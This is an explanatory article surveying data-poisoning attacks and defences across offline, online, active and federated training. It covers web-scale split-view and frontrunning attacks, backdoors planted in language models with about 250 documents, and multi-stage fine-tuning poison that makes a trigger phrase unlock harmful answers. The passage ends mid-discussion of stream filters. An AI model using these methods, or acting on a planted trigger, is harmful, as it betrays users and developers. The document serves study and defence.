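# Data poisoning in offline, online, active and distributed training

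## The stages of training and what a poisoner can touch

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), the first known attack was in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors, recommendation systems and large language models.

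How much an attacker can do depends heavily on how the victim organises training. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed dataset, while in online training it learns from a continuous stream. In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person should label. Distributed training combines computing done by many participants, sometimes thousands of phones, instead of keeping it all on the owner's machines. Many people think this leaves a model more exposed than training in one place. Whether it does depends on what each arrangement lets an attacker do, which is easiest to see by following a training example from its collection to its effect on the model.

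### How a model learns from examples

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) use malware detection as an example. Each training example pairs a program, represented as a list of numbers $x$, with a label $y$, "malicious" or "benign". A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for one example is from its label. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small.

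The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets their size. Every example adds one term to the sum, though in practice each step usually uses a small batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. A poisoned example's term pulls the parameters toward values the attacker wants, while the terms from clean examples pull in other directions.

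Papernot and colleagues point out that the whole procedure assumes the training data comes from the same distribution as the data the model will process in use. A poisoner deliberately breaks that assumption. The training program can then reduce the average loss exactly as intended and still produce a bad model.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, is the source of the standard vocabulary for describing a poisoner. It describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and distinguishes three aims. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's overall error. In the survey's example, the attacker adds points that rotate a street-sign classifier's decision boundary, so that it mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs. A targeted attack is meant to affect only particular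 inputs, which the attacker picks in advance. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker might add a small patch to some training images and give them all the same false label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the patch and handles clean images normally.

To use a backdoor, an attacker normally has to alter both the training data and the input that triggers the behaviour. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes an exception, "semantic" backdoors, where the trigger is a feature that already occurs in unaltered inputs. For example, a poisoned model might classify every green car as a bird, even in unedited photographs.

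The poisoner's aim also affects how easily the attack is detected. NIST considers general damage usually detectable, because accuracy drops, whereas a good backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. But general damage can also go unnoticed if it is small. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but, after poisoning, reaches between 78% and 82%. Its owner has no reliable benchmark for the task and may well conclude that 82% is the best the model can do.

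An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model and the training algorithm, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about them. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but a defence that withstands them will also withstand attackers who know less. In most black-box poisoning, the attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute model on it and designs poison that works on that model, hoping it will also work on the target.

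Capability covers what the attacker can alter and how much of it. A label-flip attack changes only labels, while a clean-label attack changes only inputs, subtly enough that the original labels still look right. It also matters which part of training the attacker can reach. Cinà and colleagues distinguish training from scratch, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) and outsourced training, in which the victim has a third party do all the training. A malicious contractor controls everything, but the client will test the finished model and reject a poor one, so general damage would be caught while a backdoor would pass.

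The poisoning budget is the number or share of examples that the attacker controls. Researchers have mostly quoted it as a share, and Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as small. For large models, the share alone can be very misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them, though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Comparing poisoning budgets therefore requires both the count and the share.

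### From collection to update

Data collection is the first stage of training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive from active manipulation. A passive attacker puts corrupted material on the web and waits for a scraper to collect it. This method reaches even the web-scale datasets used to train language models. An active attacker sends material directly to a system that accepts it, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

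Next, people or software label the data, and the attacker often can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus software labels it malicious or benign. Attacks that work without control over the labels are called clean-label attacks. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned data than backdoors with false labels, but they rely on weaker assumptions about what the attacker can do.

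Labelling costs money, so some systems label only part of their data. In active learning, the learner (the training program together with whoever runs it) starts from a large unlabelled pool and picks which examples to send to a human annotator. It ranks them with a score, the acquisition function, which often favours examples the current model is unsure about. Examples that score low are never labelled, so they are not used in training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who can add a few unlabelled items to the pool but cannot falsify the annotator's labels and does not know the selection algorithm. This attacker's items affect training only if they are selected, but attackers can also exploit the selection process. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, alter images imperceptibly so that they score as highly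 uncertain, which makes the learner more likely to choose them.

The stage after selection is ordering the examples. If every step averages over the whole dataset, order has no effect, because a sum is the same in any order. Order matters if the program updates the model on one example at a time. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, point out that changing the example at one position alters every later version of the model, so an attacker limited to a fixed number of changes can gain by choosing which positions to change.

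Finally, someone has to compute the update, meaning the gradient or the change in parameters. When one party computes every update, an outsider can influence training only through the data. In a round of federated learning, as Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each participant trains the model a little further on their own private data and returns the difference between the new parameters and the old. The server combines these differences, usually by averaging, and applies the result to the shared model. Google has used this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard phone keyboard. A dishonest participant can poison their private data and let the software run as intended, or they can ignore the data and send back made-up numbers. The second method is update poisoning, which much of the literature, including NIST,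 classes as "model poisoning".

Put together, the stages give an attacker five possible powers:

1. Inserting data: adding examples to the training set or altering ones already there, with or without control of the labels.
2. Timing: deciding at what point in training the poison arrives.
3. Seeing the model: inspecting its parameters or outputs while training is still going on.
4. Steering selection: making the learner more likely to choose the poisoned examples.
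5. Altering updates: sending a corrupted update directly, without deriving it from any data.

Someone who edits a web page and waits for a scraper can alter the training data but do little else. A user of a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail can also choose when to send messages, and can learn something about the model by checking which ones get through.

### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

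Most early work on poisoning assumed a fixed dataset and a single owner. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that research has since spread to online learning and to large language models. Training is offline if the owner fixes the dataset before training begins, and online if data arrives over time and the model changes as it arrives. Training is centralised if one party holds the data and computes every update, and distributed if several participants share the computation, often on data only they can see. All four combinations are possible.

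| | Centralised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | A company trains an image classifier on a downloaded dataset | Several laboratories split one frozen dataset among their machines |
| Online | A mail provider keeps retraining its spam filter on new messages | Phones keep improving a shared keyboard model from what their owners type |

Active learning is a separate distinction, based on who chooses the examples, and could in principle fit in any of the four boxes. But the learner uses the model's own scores to choose examples, so what it trains on next depends on what it has learned so far, even when the pool never changes.

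Comparisons of poisoning in centralised and federated learning can confuse the effects of distributed training with those of online training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a typical contrast: in centralised training attackers inject crafted samples or flip labels, while in federated learning they send malicious updates, and "even a single compromised participant" can bias the result. This describes the two literatures fairly, but federated learning is usually online as well as distributed, because the model changes every round and participants receive the new version before they contribute. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, someone who supplies data for ordinary data-centre training is often a static attacker, who has to hand over all the poison before training begins, whereas a participant in many federated rounds can adapt the attack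 as training proceeds. If the participant then does more harm, the cause may be the power to alter updates or the chance to watch the model and react. A centralised system that learns online could also let an attacker watch and react.

Shejwalkar and colleagues show how tightly these causes come bundled. They cross three features of an attack on federated learning: whether the attacker poisons data or updates, whether they can see the model, and whether they act once at the start or repeatedly. That makes eight combinations, of which they consider only two realistic. One is an attacker who poisons data once, without seeing the model. The other poisons updates repeatedly and sees the model whenever the server picks a device under their control. Compare those two and all three features change together. The budget changes as well, since the authors put the practical limit at about 0.1% of participants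 for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into devices. (They call the one-off attack "offline" and the repeated one "online", so in their paper the words describe the attacker's schedule and not the learner's.)

Some federated attackers can neither see the model nor take part repeatedly. With hundreds of millions of phones and a few thousand picked per round, a single phone may take part once or never, so a lone attacker has no chance to adapt between rounds. Among a few dozen banks or hospitals, everyone typically takes part in every round. Sources also disagree about how much participants can see. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats access to the parameters as the normal assumption, since the server sends the model to everyone who trains it. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply, in effect, that participants can't necessarily read the model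 they receive, because phones keep the version in training apart from the version in use and the owner has to break into the device to inspect it. Their objection seems right for phones and much weaker for institutions that run their own servers. It also means that on phones, an attacker who can see the model tends to be able to alter updates too, which makes the two abilities harder to separate in experiments.

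### A small example: ten bad values in a thousand

A small example, worked by hand, helps separate the causes. A learner uses 1,000 values between −1 and 1 to estimate an average whose true value is 0. The model is a single number $\theta$. If the loss for each value $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the gradient is $\theta - x$, and the total loss is smallest when $\theta$ equals the plain average of the values. A single number cannot encode a trigger, so the example can show general damage but not backdoors such as the one Souly and colleagues planted.

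The attacker controls 10 of the values, a budget of 1%. Suppose the other 990 are honest and average exactly 0. Training is offline and centralised, and the learner takes the plain average. The attacker's best move is to set all ten values to 1:

$$\frac{990 \times 0 + 10 \times 1}{1000} = 0.01$$

Setting them all to −1 gives −0.01, which is the furthest from 0 that the attacker can push the answer. Seeing the honest values or rearranging the list would not help.

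The limits on the values do much to keep the shift small. Without them, a single value of 1,000 would move the average by 1. Wang and Chaudhuri use the same kind of limit in their setting, where the learner forces every feature of every incoming example into the range −1 to 1. The shift is also smaller because the attacker supplies ten values but cannot choose which honest ones to overwrite. Replacing ten values of −1 with ten of 1 would double the shift to 0.02.

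If honest values fall evenly across the range, the average of 1,000 of them typically misses the true answer by about 0.018 through chance, so this attack's shift of 0.01 does less damage than chance typically does. That makes the attack a useful baseline. If the values instead arrive one at a time, or the attacker reports a finished average in place of raw values, while the budget stays at 1%, any shift beyond 0.01 comes from that one change.

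## Offline training: poison placed before training begins

In the averaging example, the attacker chose ten values and the learner then took the average. All offline poisoning happens in this order, and researchers usually write it as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p} \; A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

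$D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the poison, which must fit the attacker's budget. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison whose resulting model scores highest on $A$, the attacker's measure of success. $A$ could be the model's error on new data if the attacker wants general damage, or the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour if the attacker wants a backdoor.

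When the model is an average, the inner problem's solution has a simple formula and the best poison is obvious. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker has to train a model on the poison to find out how well it works, and train again after every change.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a shortcut for attacking one type of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples on or inside that margin determine where the boundary goes, so an attacker can calculate how it will shift if one training point moves slightly. The attack gives a real example the wrong label, moves it slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and repeats the move. In tests on distinguishing pairs of handwritten digits, a single point made this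 way raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Attackers can't do this calculation exactly for neural networks. They can approximate it, or skip the optimisation and write poison that seems likely to work.

A static attacker can't change the poison once training starts. The learner normally shuffles the data, so the attacker can't control whether the poison appears early or late in training. They also can't inspect the half-trained model and add more poison if the first batch isn't working. An attacker who knows the victim's data and methods can make up for some of this by testing the poison on their own copy of the model, but this is very expensive for a large model.

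### Fixed datasets that keep changing

Offline training assumes that the data has stopped changing, which is only partly true of datasets collected from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this.

The first, split-view poisoning, works on datasets published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption. Anyone training on it has to download the images, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. In 2022, 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains, and an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset can include expired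 domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as obscene worked over 90% of the time. They also bought several domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for evidence of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

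The second attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore use the previous snapshot to predict when it will reach article $i$:

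$$t_i \approx t_0 + \left(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\right)$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, which Wikimedia publishes. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour, and roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour. An attacker must edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but the earlier the edit, the greater the risk that it is reverted first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, with the best timing, malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles in the snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These estimates leave out blocks and limits on editing, which would surely stop anyone from vandalising Wikipedia on that scale, but an attacker may need only a handful of articles.

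Both attacks depend on when the data is collected, but the attacker still has no control over when the model trains on the poison.

The first gap has partly closed. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image's exact contents, and the most popular download tool can check them. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness,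 but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Closing both gaps would still leave the rest of the web. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a much broader route, public comment sections. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of the resulting pages survived the quality filters:

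$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Automated posting could reach that many pages, but Graf and colleagues only simulated it, and real sites may have better protection against bots. The 250 comments also probably wouldn't have the same effect as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, because the comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words).

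### Why 250 documents were enough

In pretraining experiments published in October 2025, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained models of four sizes on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

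Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means visibly garbled output. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

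Ten bad values would shift the average by 0.01 among 1,000 values but by only 0.001 among 10,000, because clean data dilutes the poison. Backdoors probably resist this dilution because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model produces after it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the remaining dilution. If this is right, the share of poisoned data matters for general damage, while the number of poisoned documents matters for backdoors.

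A static attacker can't control where the poison falls in training, so Souly and colleagues tested whether placement matters. They took Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from the middle of its training, and continued training it on text with a new backdoor that made it switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They put poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and it made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Densely packed poison was less effective per example, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In another test, they started the poisoning a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through, or just before the end, and four fully poisoned batches were enough each time.

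Fine-tuning gave similar results. The backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of clean data.

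Placement mattered more in fine-tuning, however. Poison placed at the start lost most of its effect as clean training continued. Poison placed at the end worked if there was enough of it and the learning rate had not yet fallen close to zero. Random placement, which an ordinary shuffle produces, worked best, so a static attacker probably loses little by not controlling the order.

The poison was already in the dataset when each experiment began, so these results don't measure how hard it is to get it there. The behaviours tested, gibberish and a change of language, are also simple. A backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in particular circumstances might need many more examples.

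The biggest uncertainty is whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues simulated this later training with German questions answered in English. Training on a hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to oppose it.

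Graf and colleagues found that the effect of a different kind of poison faded even without such targeted training. They pretrained models on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In one test, these texts made up 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 520,000 tokens, which is close to the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. A hundred times as much poison raised the figure only to 71.5%. After ordinary instruction tuning, the difference from a clean model was under three percentage points for both amounts of poison.

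### Poison spread over several training stages

Later training may suppress a backdoor without removing it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who poison more than one training stage. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, then train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. One method, DPO, trains the model directly on these pairs. Another first trains a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then uses an algorithm called PPO to train the language model to earn high rewards.

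The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. In some of these, Sanderson and colleagues added the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. At the preference stage, they added the same phrase to some prompts and swapped the better and worse answers.

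Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the phrase to unlock over 90% of harmful requests straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference training of either kind then brought this close to zero. Poisoning both stages gave a different picture, as these results for the smallest Qwen3 model with DPO show:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
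|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% across stages works better than using it all in one stage. The improvement from 92.8% to 100% is modest, and the budget isn't really fixed, because the percentages refer to different datasets. In the fine-tuning data, 0.5% is only about 23 examples.

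Poisoning only 2% of the refusals had almost no effect after clean PPO, and poisoning only 5% of the preference pairs had almost none either. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. Testing each stage separately would have missed this. The order of stages also matters, since the backdoor mostly failed to return when a clean DPO stage came between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO.

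The strong results come from a single attacker who uses the same trigger throughout, although the paper presents this as a danger from several attackers. With two attackers using different triggers, the later poison dominated, and the earlier trigger had a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. The more realistic threat is probably one attacker who can poison several datasets. That attacker gets something close to a second chance, even if all the poison must be in place before the first stage starts.

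### Poison Fountain

Activists have tried to poison training data on the open web. One campaign, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to send AI crawlers to a feed of faulty text and code, which a program generates afresh for every request. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, January 2026).

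Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these responses in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About two thirds contained errors such as invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. The standard filters used to build one public code dataset passed 93.6% of the faulty code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. For text, between 0.1% and 50.8% got through, depending on the filter.

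Much less of it seems to have reached crawlers. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used as a source of training data, stored 14 documents from the feed, all from the developer's own site. Private crawlers may have collected more, but AI companies don't publish what they gather. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output, so its effect on AI systems is unknown.

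The 250-document result doesn't make this campaign more threatening, because Poison Fountain has no trigger and is meant to make models worse in general. Its errors compete with a vast amount of correct text and code on the same subjects, so the share of poison matters, much as it does in the averaging example. Fourteen documents in an archive of billions of pages are very unlikely to do measurable damage, although a similar campaign that planted a backdoor could need far fewer documents than general degradation would.

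### What a guarantee can promise

Since nobody can test every possible attack, some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage. The maximum shift of 0.01 in the averaging example is a limit of this sort. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived approximate limits for simple classifiers whose owner removes outliers before training. If the attacker adds a share $\varepsilon$ of poison, and every poisoned point has to lie in the set $F$ that passes the outlier filter, then

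$$\max_{D_p \subset F} \min_\theta \big[L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon L_p(\theta)\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\Big]$$

where $L_c$ and $L_p$ are the average losses on the clean and poisoned data. The right-hand side can be computed without searching through every possible poisoned dataset. Two image datasets proved resistant, but 3% poison could raise the error on a set of film reviews from 12% to 23%. The guarantee covers only poison that is in place before training, and attackers who adapt during training require a separate proof.

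*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a guarantee that also works for neural networks. The learner splits the dataset into many parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. An added example lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 600 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 400 for another, no 99 added examples can change the outcome. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, the method could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against nine added examples. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees without training many models. Its method follows ordinary gradient descent step by step and calculates a range that must contain each parameter, whatever poison the attacker chooses within the budget.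 The ranges tend to widen as training goes on, which makes useful guarantees hard to obtain for large models.

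## Online training: the effect of order and timing

An offline attacker has no say in when the model trains on the poison. In online training, timing can matter more than the number of poisoned examples. The learner updates the model on each example as it arrives:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t, y_t)$$

The gradient depends on the current parameters $\theta_t$, which depend on every earlier example, so the same examples in a different order usually lead to a different result.

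Suppose the averaging learner receives its 1,000 values one at a time, starts from an estimate of 0 and uses a fixed step size of 0.05. The gradient is $\theta - x$, so each update is

$$\text{new estimate} = 0.95 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.05 \times \text{value}$$

Every update shrinks the influence of all earlier values by 5%. Suppose every honest value is 0. If the attacker's ten values of 1 arrive last, the final estimate is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. An offline attacker would need 400 poisoned values to produce the same estimate. If the ten values arrive first, the 990 honest updates after them reduce the shift to less than $10^{-22}$.

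Poison placed at ten random positions shifts the final estimate by 0.01 on average, as it did offline. Online training therefore gives this attacker an advantage, on average, only if they control the timing. The attacker also has to know when someone will use the estimate, because 14 more honest values roughly halve the shift from well-timed poison, and 72 reduce it to 0.01.

A learner can remove this weakness by using a step size of $1/t$, which makes the estimate a plain average of all values so far. The ten values then shift the final estimate by 0.01 wherever they appear in the sequence. But the average reacts very slowly to real change, which is a problem for learners such as spam filters that have to keep up with new kinds of spam.

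### Choosing where to put the poison

The best position also depends on which models the attacker wants to harm. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish a semi-online attacker, who cares only about the final model, from a fully-online attacker, who wants to maximise the total damage to all the models produced during training. The first aim makes sense if, for example, a company will train on a stream and then deploy the result, and the second if a program predicts share prices while it is still learning. If $f$ measures the damage, the first attacker maximises $f(\theta_T)$ and the second maximises $\sum_t f(\theta_t)$.

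These aims can call for opposite placements. The table shows what ten poisoned values do to the averaging learner with three step sizes:

| Step size | Position of poison | Shift in final estimate | Average shift over all 1,000 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Last ten | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | First ten | Almost 0 | 0.01 |
| $1/t$ | Last ten | 0.01 | 0.00006 |
| $1/t$ | First ten | 0.01 | 0.06 |
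| $0.25/t$ | Last ten | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| $0.25/t$ | First ten | 0.17 | 0.23 |

With a step size of $0.25/t$, the steps soon become too small to correct early mistakes, so poisoning early works best for either aim.

Wang and Chaudhuri studied the same question for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their attacker can change up to $K$ examples in the stream. To find out how a small change to example $x_i$ would affect the final model, they use the chain rule:

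$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_T)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

In the averaging example with a fixed step, the last factor is 0.05 and each factor linking one model to the next is 0.95, so each later update reduces an example's influence by 5%. Neighbouring examples share most of these factors, so the attacker can compute all the gradients in one backward pass through the stream.

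Trying every set of $K$ positions would take far too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri tested three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the largest gradient. The interval attack tries blocks of $K$ consecutive examples and keeps the best. The teach-and-reinforce attack makes some of its $K$ changes at the start to teach the model a wrong rule, then spaces the rest evenly through the stream to stop the model from recovering.

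They ran these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: synthetic points, handwritten digits, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam. The learner's step size stayed constant, shrank slowly (in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$) or shrank fast (in proportion to $1/t$). On three of the datasets, the fast schedule was $0.25/t$.

The positions of the poison largely match the table. With constant or slowly shrinking steps, the incremental and interval attacks put most of the poison at the end when only the final model counted. When every model counted, they concentrated it at the beginning, although the incremental attack spread its changes more widely on the two image datasets. With fast-shrinking steps, both attacks concentrated the poison at the beginning for either aim. This schedule was also the most vulnerable of the three.

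The best online attack did more damage than either simple label flipping or poison designed for offline training and inserted at random positions. Wang and Chaudhuri show the size of the gain only in graphs. The comparison with offline poison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because that poison was also designed for a different training procedure. The online attacker also knows the entire stream in advance, including the honest examples. That could be realistic for someone who can edit a stored log before the learner processes it, but an attacker on a live stream would have to react as the model changes.

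As a defence, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of the models from the second half of the stream, though they didn't test it. It would work well in the averaging example. With a fixed step of 0.05, each poisoned value adds at most 1 to the sum of all later estimates, so ten poisoned values can shift the average of the last 500 estimates by at most 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the final estimate alone. The drawback is again a slower response to real change.

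### Filtering a stream

The learner can also screen each example before training on it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses four such defences for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Its semi-online attacker picks a target model $\theta^*$ and adds up to $K$ examples anywhere in the stream to steer the final model toward $\theta^*$.

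The simplest defence rejects any example whose size $\lVert x \rVert$ is above a limit $R$. This stops a single huge example from wrecking the model, but the attacker can still reach the target quickly with small ones. Each poisoned example points from the current model toward the target, so each update closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The attacker gets within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target if

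$$K > C \log\frac{\lVert \theta^* \rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ depends on $R$ and the step size. The logarithm means that extra precision is cheap. In the averaging example, each value of 1 closes 5% of the gap between the estimate and 1, so about 45 values close 90% of it and another 45 close 99%. A tighter limit raises $C$, roughly in proportion to $1/R$ when $R$ is small, but it also throws away more honest examples.

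Honest labelling can be a much stronger defence. Suppose the attacker supplies unlabelled examples and a person or program outside the attacker's control labels them, an arrangement known as a labelling oracle. In logistic regression, each update adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the model, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. All the attacker can do is add up positive multiples of the points $yx$ that honest labelling allows. Wang and colleagues prove two results about these points:

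- If they include a short line from the origin in the direction from the model to the target, the attacker can again get close in a logarithmic number of steps.
- If they all lie in a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and no point in that set lies in the direction of the target, then no number of examples will reach it.

Correct labels can stop an attacker who wants to reverse a spam filter's judgement, because each correctly labelled message pushes the filter the right way. But they don't prevent every attack. An attacker could send spam full of an ordinary word like "invoice", and the correct label would teach the filter to distrust messages containing that word.

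Between these two cases, the outcome can depend on what sizes of example are available. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to move a single parameter from 0.5 to 1 with a step size of 1. One example of size 1.63 is enough. If only examples of size 10 are available, the attack takes at least eight, and with size 20 it takes at least 551, because the model already classifies such large examples confidently and learns almost nothing from them. An example of size 2.5 overshoots to 1.06, and more examples of that size push the parameter further from the target.

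The other two defences compare each example with the average of its class, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, which the learner calculates from clean data that the attacker can't touch:

$$\text{centroid filter: } \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le \tau \qquad\qquad \text{slab filter: } \big|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y)\big| \le \tau$$

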